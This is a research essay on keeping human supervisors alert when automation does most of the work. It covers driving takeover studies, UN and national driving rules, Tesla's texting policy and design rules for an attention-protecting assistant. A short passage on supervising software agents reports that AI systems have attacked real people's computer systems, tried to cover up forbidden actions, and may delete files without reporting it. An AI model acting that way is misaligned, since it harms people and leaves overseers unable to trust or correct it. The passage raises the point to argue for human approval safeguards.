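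This is strong evidence that an idle Level 3 driver gets tired, but weaker evidence that the memory task prevented fatigue. The abstract gives a length only for the drive without a task, and part of the difference may come from driving time alone. Coyne and colleagues also recorded takeovers, but the abstract reports differences only in fatigue and its bodily signs.

The table sets these results side by side, together with a 15-minute quiz experiment from the review by Jarosch and colleagues.

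| Experiment | Sleepiness or tiredness | Speed of response | Quality of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes, quiz or monotonous task | No difference in reported sleepiness | Braked 0.62 s sooner after the quiz | Two collisions after the quiz, four after the monotonous task |
| 15 minutes, quiz or no task | Less drowsy with the quiz | No comparison given | No difference |
| 45 minutes, trivia, phone call or neither | Less tired with either activity | No difference in braking for the van | No difference in crashes |
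| Memory task, or 50 minutes with no task | Less fatigue with the task | No comparison given | No comparison given |

None of these experiments found a clear improvement in takeover quality. At best, a quiz keeps people from getting drowsy and may help them respond faster after a long journey, provided it leaves their hands free.

### Waiting for a break in the task

A request can also come at a bad moment in the task. In the texting experiment from the review by Jarosch and colleagues, Bernhard Wandtner's team paid drivers for each message they finished. The request came when drivers had only a few characters left to type and the car was eight seconds from a sharp bend. Drivers still finished about 70 percent of the messages, taking the wheel with one hand and typing with the other, and kept their lane less well as a result.

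One remedy is to end the task when the car requests a takeover. Wandtner's team found that people reacted faster and felt safer when the screen went black at that moment. An assistant that runs on the car's own display can do this easily, but it has no such control over a printed book.

*Determining key parameters with data-assisted analysis of conditionally automated driving* offers some support for this approach. In that study, how drivers held a device before the request did not affect the overall quality of the takeover, but handling it during the takeover affected their attention. Getting people to stop the task promptly may therefore matter more than how they were doing it.

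The other remedy is to make the request at a better moment. Philipp Wintersberger and colleagues have explored cars that wait until the driver is between tasks, for instance after she has sent one message and before she starts the next. This is attractive because she has no unfinished sentence to keep in mind. But a car that delays the request by five seconds at 120 km/h travels 167 metres in that time, which is most of the distance that a seven-second time budget provides.

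Waiting therefore makes sense only when the car can predict the takeover well in advance, as it can with a motorway exit. If there is a crashed vehicle around a bend, the car has to issue the request at once, and blacking out the screen is the better remedy. An assistant can also create the break itself. If the exit is four minutes away, it can offer a two-minute quiz instead of an episode of a series, and tell the driver why. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, though only a few studies had tested this.

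Letting drivers choose their activity may also help. In another experiment in the review, people took over in 2.4 seconds when they had picked the activity and in 3.0 seconds when the researchers had assigned the same kind of activity. Perhaps people feel freer to drop something that nobody asked them to do. If so, drivers may take over more slowly when an assistant assigns tasks than when it only makes them available.

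### How far simulators can be trusted

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so people may feel less pressure to respond quickly. Jarosch and colleagues describe one comparison in which takeover times in a critical situation were similar in a simulator and on a test track. In another, where nothing was urgent, people took over faster in real traffic than in a simulator.

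Takeover times measured in real cars vary widely. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Test drivers who were watching for trouble probably made many of those takeovers. Shi and Bengler's participants took five or six times as long on a test track. In another test-track experiment, by Wintersberger and colleagues, people began to steer within 1.0 to 1.3 seconds.

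Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked drivers to do and what they timed. Shi and Bengler's drivers saw no reason to hurry, because the car in front was only speeding up, and they were timed until they pressed a button. A first movement of the wheel comes much sooner. The ranking of the tasks is therefore more likely to hold on real roads than the times in seconds, and a manufacturer cannot take its time budget from an average in the literature. Researchers' recommended budgets range from five to 15 seconds.

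The type of road also affects takeover time. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 18 drivers took over in a simulated city and on a simulated motorway after listening to music, watching a video, or reading news and summarising it aloud. Takeovers took longer in the city (d = 0.68), and this difference was larger than any between the activities. Drivers were least aware of the traffic after summarising the news. Takeovers were slowest after the news task on the motorway and after the video in the city.

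Only 12 or 13 drivers had usable times, so the exact order means little. The effect of the city is easier to believe, because drivers have more to take in there before they can act. An assistant that knows the route could stop offering videos before the car leaves the motorway.

### When drivers pick up tasks at Level 2

Drivers may also find other things to do at Level 2, although they are supposed to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies that compared partial automation with manual driving.

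With the automation on, people looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation (0.51). This held on real roads as well as in simulators. They also took up more side activities, such as texting or using the radio. That increase was 0.76 standard deviations in simulators but only 0.11 on real roads, where it was not statistically significant. The simulator figure comes from three groups of participants, and Vasta and Biondi found signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished.

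There is therefore good evidence that Level 2 drivers look away, but much weaker evidence that they take up more side activities. Side activities could be more common than the road studies suggest, because all but one of the studies had an experimenter in the car, and few people would start texting next to someone watching them drive. The Uber operators in Tempe and Pittsburgh behaved differently once they were alone.

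Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between partial automation and manual driving, which fits the mixed results from earlier studies. They suggest that some drivers look around because supervising the car bores them. One study they cite found that only drivers experienced with the automation felt a lower workload when using it. If experienced drivers are also the most bored, they would be the most likely to accept an assistant's offer of a video, and experiments on newcomers would underestimate how often people accept.

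## What traffic rules let drivers do while the car drives itself

Whether a driver can legally watch a video suggested by an AI assistant while the car drives itself depends on the level of automation and the country. Traffic law applies to the driver, while vehicle regulations apply to the manufacturer and set the requirements a car must meet before it can be sold. An assistant running on the driver's phone may fall under neither, because it is not a driver or part of the car.

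### Ten seconds at Level 3

The main vehicle rule for Level 3 is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. It originally limited them to 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023.

The car must keep checking that the driver is available. She must be in her seat with her belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that she could take over, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise the car warns her immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

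These checks would probably have detected the six people who nodded off in Mahajan and colleagues' simulator, though perhaps not straight away. They are much worse at detecting inattention. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in her seat, so the car can classify her as available while she knows nothing about the traffic.

When a handover is predictable, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. If something unexpected happens, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. In both cases it keeps driving while it waits and makes the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car brings itself to a stop with its hazard lights on, but it may not begin stopping until ten seconds after the request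 unless there is a severe failure.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the maximum for this kind of stop, takes another 163 metres. The request to take over must therefore come at least 520 metres before an exit.

This gives drivers more time than the seven seconds they get in many takeover experiments. The car must also brake hard automatically if a collision is imminent, so crash rates from simulators without this backup probably overstate the danger of a slow takeover in an approved car. However, a car that has stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

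When the car requests a takeover, it must also suspend whatever the driver was doing on its built-in displays. The rule applies whether the driver chose a film herself or a built-in assistant suggested it. It has some experimental support, since Wandtner's team found that people reacted faster when the screen went black.

However, the rule covers only the car's own displays, so a film on a phone would keep playing. A spoken quiz also seems to fall outside the wording because it needs no display. A carmaker could easily make its assistant stop talking at the same moment, but Regulation 157 does not clearly require it.

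### German drivers and British users-in-charge

Each country decides what the driver must do. Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed the driver of a Level 3 car to turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, as long as she can still notice when she needs to act. She must take over without delay when the car requests it, or when she realises, or obvious circumstances should have made her realise, that the car can no longer drive itself as intended.

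The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge", which was proposed by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms. This is a person who sits in the car and could operate the controls but is not legally driving while the self-driving feature is on. She does not have to monitor the road, and she is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. She can lose that protection if she does not respond to a takeover request within the time allowed. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

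German law makes the driver a backup for some failures that the car doesn't report, while British law relies on the car to detect them. If snow begins to cover the road and the car fails to request a takeover, a German driver who should obviously have noticed the snow must take over, but a British user-in-charge has no general duty to watch for it.

To comply with the German rule, an assistant would have to keep the driver somewhat aware of her surroundings. A podcast probably does, but a film with noise-cancelling headphones may not. Regulation 157's availability checks would not distinguish between the two.

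Both laws focus on the person in the driving seat, and neither makes an exception for a task that an assistant suggested. A German driver who missed the snow because she was watching a film could hardly defend herself by saying that the car had recommended it. But neither law directly prohibits an assistant from making the suggestion.

### British research on other activities

Before Britain wrote its Act, the government asked the research company TRL which activities would be safe in a Level 3 car. Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues (2020), in *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles*, reviewed 40 papers and found no clear basis for a list of safe and unsafe tasks. The strongest evidence was against handheld devices. They suggested that drivers do all such activities through the car's own screen, which the car can switch off.

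Drivers may not stick to what the rules allow. In one study in the review, 49 people made a simulated 30-minute commute five days in a row and could do whatever they liked while the car drove. Eighty percent used a smartphone at some point, and a quarter read something on paper. Some moved their seats back or swapped their driving glasses for reading glasses. One person slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday, although the simulator had no driver monitoring to wake them.

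Kinnear and colleagues expected the low speed limit, then 60 km/h, and the availability checks to reduce some of the risks, but warned that higher speeds would need more research. At today's limit, a car travels more than twice as far during a ten-second takeover.

The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested particular activities with 97 people in two driving simulators. Each person made eight motorway trips, each with two to four minutes of automated driving. They watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, sipped water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. The car then requested a takeover because roadworks were coming up or a traffic jam had cleared.

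People put the magazine down fairly easily. Those with a phone often kept using it after they started driving, which made their takeovers quick but not necessarily safe. Even putting the lid back on a pen could interfere with taking over. After the request to take over, participants rarely checked their mirrors and looked mostly at the road and the speedometer.

Some people took longer than ten seconds, so the researchers doubted that ten seconds was enough. They also cite earlier studies in which response times ranged from 3 to 20 seconds. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, similarly conclude that ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding task but may be too short after an absorbing one or in a complicated situation.

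Under Regulation 157, the car must wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it may start its stop, though the British study treats the ten seconds as the driver's deadline. A driver who needs 12 seconds might find the car slowing down, which is inconvenient and could surprise the traffic behind her, but the car would still be under control. The study's finding that people took over quickly while still using a phone is more worrying, because no time limit prevents that.

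The study has other limitations. A few minutes is too short for boredom to set in, so the results probably make doing nothing look better than it is. The researchers told participants to take over when they felt "ready and safe to do so", but did not define a safe takeover. At one site people took control with the wheel or pedals, and at the other they said "Ready to drive" and a researcher handed over control, so takeover times from the two sites are not strictly comparable.

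### Eyes on the road at Level 2

At Level 2 the driver may not look away from the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), says that cars should discourage any activity that would not be allowed in manual driving. It requires them to monitor both the driver's hands and her eyes. The table shows how soon a car travelling above 10 km/h must respond if she keeps looking away.

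| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask her to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Tell her to take control immediately | 433 m |
| 18 s | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

Manufacturers may warn drivers sooner than the rules require, and for some hazards they would need to. In the Tempe crash, a warning at the latest permitted moment would have come just as the operator was looking up anyway.

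The regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, like hers, but lets them decide how. If the situation allows, a driver can count as visually engaged again after looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, which is hardly long enough to take in much of the traffic.

The larger gap is that current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", according to Regulation 171. A driver deep in conversation with an assistant would pass every check if her hands were on the wheel and her eyes were forward. Where the law lets people talk hands-free while driving manually, the regulation gives carmakers little reason to prevent such a conversation.

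A carmaker would work against the regulation's stated aim of keeping drivers from extra activities if its assistant offered them a film at Level 2. The regulation applies to the approval of vehicles, so it does not cover an independent app on the driver's phone. It leaves drivers' duties to traffic law.

Critics think the rules are already too weak for the way people use these systems. The European Transport Safety Council warns in its briefing *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that drivers overestimate Level 2 systems and treat them as if they needed no supervision.

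UN negotiators have been preparing a revision that would let Level 2 cars start manoeuvres themselves away from motorways, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The draft would also cover periods of hands-off driving and strengthen driver monitoring. Norway's representative welcomed the monitoring but objected that the other changes might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision was meant to add new uses, not to correct safety problems. The negotiators sent the draft for a vote in June 2026.

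### The new global rules

That same month, on 24 June, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They go beyond motorway lane keeping and cover systems whether or not they need a person as a backup.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that if a system needs a person to take over, it must verify that she is ready before it hands over control. If she isn't ready or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. Verifying readiness comes closer to testing whether she can take over than checking for blinking does, but its value depends on what counts as ready.

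One proposal during the drafting concerned where the user had looked. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a list of relevant areas that included the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. The user might need to look at just one area or several, depending on the situation. A requirement to check the mirrors before a lane change would address a weakness that the British researchers found. It could also give an assistant a useful last task: telling the driver where to look.

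The rules still have to pass into national law. Wang (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports that China helped to write them and has drafted its own mandatory standard, which was going through approval in June. The standard sets safety requirements for different levels of automation and strengthens user training and information to prevent misuse and excessive trust. That might lead a carmaker to explain the risks of watching a film, but training is a weak safeguard if the car then offers drivers a film.

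The United States also took part in the drafting, but it had no federal regulation for automated driving when Hua and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2025. As of April 2025, only California and Nevada had approved a Level 3 system, made by Mercedes-Benz, for conditions such as heavy motorway traffic at up to 40 mph. In January 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft global rules. According to its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries are expected to start the process of adopting such rules but may decide that they cannot incorporate them. The UN vote therefore did not by itself change what American drivers may do.

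### Texting in a Tesla

Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system. On 4 December 2025, an X user asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether the latest version let people text while it drove. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). A month earlier, he had told shareholders that Tesla would soon be comfortable with drivers doing other things.

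Electrek explained that Tesla was switching off its cars' warnings about phone use in certain situations. EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) reports that texting while driving was still illegal in 49 states and that the driver was still liable. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving* notes that about half the states also ban any handheld phone use at the wheel.

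A glance at a phone is less dangerous on an empty road than in a busy street, but a rule that allows texting only in light traffic has a weakness, because the system that assesses the traffic is the one the driver is supposed to be checking. If it misidentifies a pedestrian, as Uber's software did in Tempe, it may also wrongly classify the road as clear enough for texting. An assistant that used the car's sensors to choose quiet moments for a task would have the same weakness.

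NHTSA was already investigating Tesla's system in about 2.88 million cars when Musk made his remark. No regulator seems to have announced action specifically against the looser phone monitoring since then. Tesla kept some restrictions and could still suspend a driver's access to the system after five attention violations.

Some owners now try to beat the remaining checks. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes drivers posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while the car drives. The videos don't show how common this behaviour is, or whether the change in December caused it.

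In September 2026, Musk promoted a video of a 98-year-old man who said he did not watch the road while his Tesla drove. Lambert (2026), in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*, argues that this is the kind of misuse behind the lawsuits over Tesla crashes. A company's encouragement could matter in such a lawsuit even where traffic law holds only the driver responsible. If an assistant offered a Level 2 driver a film shortly before a crash, her lawyers would probably ask for the assistant's log, which could show what it had offered and when.

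## What separates helpful tasks from harmful ones

In one driving experiment, occasional trivia questions reduced missed hazards by more than 60 percent. Phones and books had the opposite effect in a reactor experiment, where the number of people who cleared an alarm fell from 14 to 8. The table lists features that might explain the difference. "Left alone" refers to what people did when nobody gave them an extra task.

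| Case | Warning and time to act | Uses | Length | Reward | Trigger | Left alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash: phone | Alert 0.2 s before impact; 2 to 4 s if watching | Eyes | Much of the trip | Entertainment or work | Own choice | Looked down 34% of the time | Fatal crash |
| Flight 188: laptops and talk | Silent messages; over an hour | Eyes, ears, hands | About 15 min | Better work schedule | Own choice | Started the activity themselves | Flew past destination |
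| Drone missions (Cummings and colleagues) | Prompts; minutes | Mostly eyes and hands | Up to the person | Entertainment | Own choice | Not watching 44% of the time | Slightly worse scores with less attention, not significant |
| Reactor: phones and books | Alarm; tens of minutes | Eyes, hands | Up to the person | Entertainment | Own choice | Gazed around the room | 8 of 18 cleared the alarm, against 14 of 18 |
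| Digit puzzles (St. John and Risser, 2007) | None; 0.4 s | Ears, memory | Seconds | None | A missed target | Had nothing else to do | 30% fewer misses, same as a ring tone |
| Trivia (Mishler and Chen) | None; 5 s | Ears, voice | Seconds, 8 times in 45 min | None | Preset | Had nothing else to do | 98.0% of hazards caught, against 94.5% |
| Road questions (Bai and Feng) | Announced in some drives; seconds | Eyes | Seconds, about once a minute | None | Timer | Used phones, chatted | Faster takeovers and fewer crashes, but hardly any effect alongside paid anagrams |
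| Voice assistant (Mahajan and colleagues) | Takeover request; no great hurry | Ears, voice | 30 to 60 s | None | Timer | 6 of 24 nodded off | Nobody nodded off; takeover time hardly changed |
| Texting (Wandtner's team) | Takeover request; 8 s | Eyes, hands | One message | Pay per message | Assigned | Not tested | Finished 70% of messages and kept their lane less well |

Whether a task helps or harms probably depends most on what the person would otherwise be doing. This would explain why questions about the road helped drivers who had phones but not drivers who were already watching the road.

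Whether a task occupies the hands also matters, and the evidence for this is much stronger. Across many studies, holding a device delayed takeovers by 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free delayed them by 0.29 seconds.

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Mahajan and colleagues' voice assistant kept people awake but didn't reliably make their takeovers faster, so whether it looks helpful depends on which of the two is measured.

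The other features are harder to judge. No experiment in the table isolated the effect of a reward or gave people the same task in short and long versions. Only one small experiment compared tasks timed to lapses with tasks timed at random.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns silent failures that happen during a task. The experiments with trivia and voice assistants separated the task from the critical event. St. John and Risser let them overlap, and the digit task interfered with detection. Most of the other experiments could therefore measure a task's benefit more easily than its harm.

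### A simple model

A task can make a lapse of attention less likely but slow down someone who is alert. Let a be the chance that the supervisor's attention has lapsed when the automation fails, and m the chance that an alert supervisor still acts too late. If a lapsed supervisor always fails, then

chance of failure = a + (1 − a)m

The numbers below are invented.

| | a | m | Chance of failure |
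|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.118 |
| Light task | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.088 |
| Light task, silent failures | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.184 |

In the second row, the task prevents more failures by reducing lapses than it causes through delay. In the third, it loses this advantage because an alert supervisor who is busy with the task often fails to notice the problem in time. With these lapse rates, the task helps overall only if m is below about 0.081. An idle supervisor would also find silent failures harder to notice, but in the third row she would still do better than the busy one unless her own m were above about 0.093.

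How often the task occurs can matter as much as what it is. Suppose an alert driver misses every silent failure that begins while she is answering a question, and each question takes her ten seconds. Eight questions in 45 minutes take up 3 percent of her time and give an m of about 0.05, so the task still helps overall. One question a minute takes up 17 percent and raises m to about 0.18. The assumption that she misses every such failure is too pessimistic for questions about the road, since she may notice the hazard while looking for the answer, but it seems about right for an absorbing phone message.

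The model also gives a reason to leave attentive people alone. If an idle supervisor has only a 0.03 chance of a lapse, her chance of failure is 0.049. A task that eliminated lapses but raised m to 0.05 would increase her chance of failure slightly, to 0.05.

The model's weakest assumption is that a lapsed supervisor always fails. A good alarm can bring her attention back. If an alarm recovers eight in ten lapsed supervisors, and they then do as well as anyone else, the chance of failure drops to 0.040 for the idle supervisor and 0.058 for the one with the task, so the task now makes failure more likely. When an alarm will announce the problem, whether the task helps therefore depends on how well the alarm works on someone who is drowsy or daydreaming.

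A task might also cause lapses, as the title of a conference abstract by Chidharom, Rosenberg and Vogel (2025), *Lapses of sustained attention occur when goals compete*, suggests, so *a* could go up instead of down. The model leaves out how bad each failure is, how well the person handles the car after taking over, and what happens to her skills over months of watching. It doesn't justify any particular number, but it shows which numbers an experiment would have to measure.

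### Leave the time empty

Almost any second activity makes monitoring somewhat worse while it lasts. Casner and Schooler's pilots made 82 percent of their altitude callouts when they were only monitoring and 42 percent when talking or using equipment. Helton and Russell's students responded fastest after a break in which they did nothing. An assistant that stays quiet also avoids interrupting the supervisor at a bad moment. Mkrtchyan and colleagues concluded that alerts may not suit operators who can keep their attention on the job.

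People rarely leave idle time empty. They pick up phones, start conversations or fall asleep. The Conversation reports that watching for hazards without using the controls much can make drivers less alert after only ten minutes. In the online survey *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79 percent of respondents said they always watched the road when driving manually, but only 62 percent said so of partially automated driving. They also reported slightly more texting with the automation on. Respondents were reporting whether they did what they were supposed to, so the true figures are probably worse.

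Experimenters can take away people's phones, as they did in the reactor experiment, where the people without distractions did better. Control room managers could do the same, but carmakers mostly cannot. An assistant's task in a car should therefore be compared with whatever the driver would otherwise have found to do.

### Fill it lightly

The best light task is a spoken question every few minutes that takes seconds to answer, offers no reward and stops at once when the supervisor must intervene. Mishler and Chen similarly recommend infrequent, intermittent breaks with a task unrelated to driving. Mahajan and colleagues' voice assistant, which kept every driver awake, also supports this idea, because leaving a supervisor's attention free does not help if she falls asleep.

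But mental tasks given on a schedule showed no benefit in the two Air Force experiments, and drivers in the trivia experiment were given nothing else to do. A driver using a phone could answer an easy question, such as whether January is the first month of the year, without looking up, and the question would then be a second distraction.

Light tasks therefore make most sense for a drowsy driver at Level 3, whose car will tell her when to take over. But the evidence that they keep her awake is stronger than the evidence that they improve how she then responds. Light tasks are riskier at Level 2, despite Mishler and Chen's result, at least until someone tests them with a phone within the driver's reach and automation that fails without warning while she is answering questions.

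### Fill it only with the supervised task

Questions about the process can prepare a supervisor to intervene in a way that trivia cannot. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Such operators keep in mind their own predictions and decisions about the process more than the raw readings. Someone who has to take over quickly without that preparation can act only on minimal information. An assistant that asks the operator what the reactors are likely to do next might keep her prepared throughout the shift.

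A more direct approach is to give her back some of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues found that ten minutes of manual control improved later monitoring. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, describe two experiments on timing these periods. In one, people switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder. In the other, drivers controlled the car better when the automation handed back control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had looked away for too long. A lapse in attention may therefore be a bad time to hand over control, even if it is a good time to ask a question.

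Bainbridge also raises the best objection to this approach. Employers have long made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but, she writes, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Mishler and Chen's road questions may have failed for a related reason, since drivers could answer them without watching the lane that mattered. Bainbridge also warns against staging extra failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

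Her point about computer-generated displays raises a further difficulty, because a computer that can work out the values the process should have can also do the checking. An assistant that asks the operator which reactor has drifted furthest from its set temperature already has the answer. If the drift is dangerous, the assistant should raise the alarm itself. The question is worth asking only if answering it improves the operator's understanding. For that purpose, "Which reactor would you worry about if the cooling water got warmer?" is better than a question the operator can answer by reading three numbers.

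### Do not rely on an idle person at all

Perhaps nobody should have the job of waiting for a machine to fail. Bainbridge argues that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it, so alarms have to detect rare faults. Somebody must still notice when the alarms fail, which happens even less often. Companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator also gets less practice, although taking over in an emergency requires more skill than normal operation.

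Her half-hour limit is too strict as a general rule, since the drivers in Mishler and Chen's study still caught most hazards after 45 minutes. But those hazards came more than once a minute, and her argument is about faults that may not occur for months.

The remedy she proposes depends on how fast a failure develops:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is wrong.
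- If a failure takes only a few seconds and gives no earlier sign, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

She adds that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Uber's test car went against nearly all of this advice. The operator had seconds to act and almost no warning, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off. Volvo's simulations of the crash with that braking switched on suggest that a redesign can achieve much more than a better way of passing the time. The hypothetical light task above cuts failures by only a quarter, from 0.118 to 0.088. Automation that safely handled a quarter of its own failures would achieve the same reduction, as long as the supervisor did not become more complacent as a result.

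In *In search of vigilance*, Hancock (2013) holds designers responsible for the vigilance decrement. He compares it to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment, because designers create the problem by forcing people to monitor. He thinks a watcher whose detection falls is adapting sensibly to bad conditions, and that better work design should remove the need for such monitoring. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Don Norman argue that automation is most dangerous when it does most of the job but not all of it.

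There are two ways out of that middle stage. One is to remove the driver's role, as Google did in 2014 with a prototype that had no steering wheel or brakes, according to Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*. The other is to keep the person driving. Several safety experts told The Irish Times in *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) that partial automation should stay in the background and guide the driver gently. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most drivers responded early to hazards when driving manually but tended to react late when supervising. Cabrall and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which a steering wheel that nudged drivers in the right direction, but always left them some control, made them safer and steadier.

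Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue from psychology and neuroscience that perfect vigilance is impossible. They would give continuous watching to machines and save people for work that needs context and judgement. Their premise supports less than it might seem to, because safety requires only a low enough miss rate. Attention that fluctuates several times a second, as they say it does, can still catch a hazard that stays visible for five seconds. In a shorter article, *Designing for human attention*, they propose the more useful goal of designing systems in which "imperfect attention is sufficient".

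They do not want to remove people entirely, because then nobody could catch the automation's failures. *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2025) goes further and calls human variability an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual safety measures would work. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) also supports keeping people involved, although it calls passive monitoring "perhaps the worst possible fit" for human attention. Sharpe and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI systems become more reliable and take over the first look at X-rays or plant data. In a team, each person may also assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a mistake.

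In practice, millions of people already have such jobs. According to an estimate in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, 60 percent of new vehicles sold in 2025 would have partial automation. Drone operators already work those 12-hour shifts. Better displays may not be enough. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber et al. (2019) contrast Hancock's view with that of Joel Warm and his colleagues, who hold that automation keeps turning active control into monitoring however good the display is. Casner and Hutchins themselves later turned to training standards for drivers of partially automated cars in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019).

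Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on keeping supervisors engaged and found that fewer than about 5 percent of the studies recommended avoiding the supervisory role. This advice may be rare because it is impractical, or just because of the sample, since researchers who study how to keep supervisors engaged have mostly accepted that the role will exist.

Redesign is the best answer for a company that has not yet built its system, particularly if a failure would leave a person only seconds to act. It does little for an operator who is on shift tonight. An assistant that makes her wait more bearable may also make her employer less inclined to change the job. But the same assistant could also take over some of the watching and help at the moment of handover. Sharpe and colleagues suggest AI summaries of the situation and a gradual return to control for people who have had too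 little to do. They know of no such handover procedure that anyone has validated and put into use in a safety-critical industry.

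## How to train an assistant to protect a supervisor's attention

An operator on shift tonight needs help before anyone can redesign her job, and she may well have an AI assistant on her console or phone. How well it can protect her attention depends partly on its training and partly on the information it receives.

### Three kinds of assistant

| | Built into the supervised system | App on a phone | Workplace scheduler |
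|---|---|---|---|
| Has access to | Alarms, planned handovers, perhaps a camera facing the supervisor | What the user tells it, and the time | The duty roster, waiting chores and their deadlines |
| Lacks | Failures that the automation has not detected | Any direct view of the process or its alarms | The state of the process and of the operator |
| Can do at an alert | Stop talking and clear its screen | Stop when the user mentions the alert | Postpone tasks, if someone has connected it to the alarms |

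The built-in assistant has the most information, but it misses what the automation misses. A phone app may not detect that its user is supervising anything. It can look for hints, such as a 3 a.m. message that mentions a control room, or ask. Without a link to the alarms, it should assume that one could sound at any moment.

A scheduler, which assigns chores such as paperwork and training modules, has the roster, so it doesn't need to infer who is on duty. But an operator can't easily refuse work that her employer's software assigns, and drivers were slower to take over control when they were doing an assigned activity than when they were doing one they had picked. A scheduler that counts completed chores would also make an operator who watches her screens all night look idle. It is usually safest for the scheduler to leave the chore for someone who is not on watch.

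### Waiting for software agents

Programmers and office workers now supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks with little help. Someone running three agents may wait 20 minutes before one needs her attention, and an assistant could easily fill that time with email.

Filling a supervisor's idle time is often harmless. If an agent stops and waits for approval before it changes anything important, the supervisor can finish her email first, and the only loss is time. She has longer to respond than the driver of a Level 3 automated car, who must take over within seconds.

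An agent that acts without asking can delete files or send a message before the supervisor can look up, and it may not report what it has done. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. For the supervisor, those are silent failures. Bainbridge's advice for fast failures applies here too, so the software should block irreversible actions until a person approves them, whatever that person is doing meanwhile.

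A supervisor's approval is a safeguard only if she reads what she approves. If she approves agents' actions between emails, she could easily become complacent, as Parasuraman's participants did when they had other work. An assistant could help by holding her emails until she has finished reading a request. But if the assistant runs on the same model as the agents, it should not tell her that a request looks routine, because both could misjudge the same danger.

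### What the assistant should do

The experiments support some of these rules better than others, but together they are specific enough to train and test:

1. Look for signs that the user is on duty. If there are some and the answer would change the response, ask one short question.
2. Leave a supervisor alone if she is watching well.
3. If her attention has wandered, ask about the thing she is supposed to be watching.
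4. If she is drowsy and an alarm will announce any failure, offer short spoken tasks that she can drop in the middle of a sentence. If she is short of sleep, suggest that she stop or call for relief.
5. Attach no points, streaks, progress bars or cliffhangers to any task.
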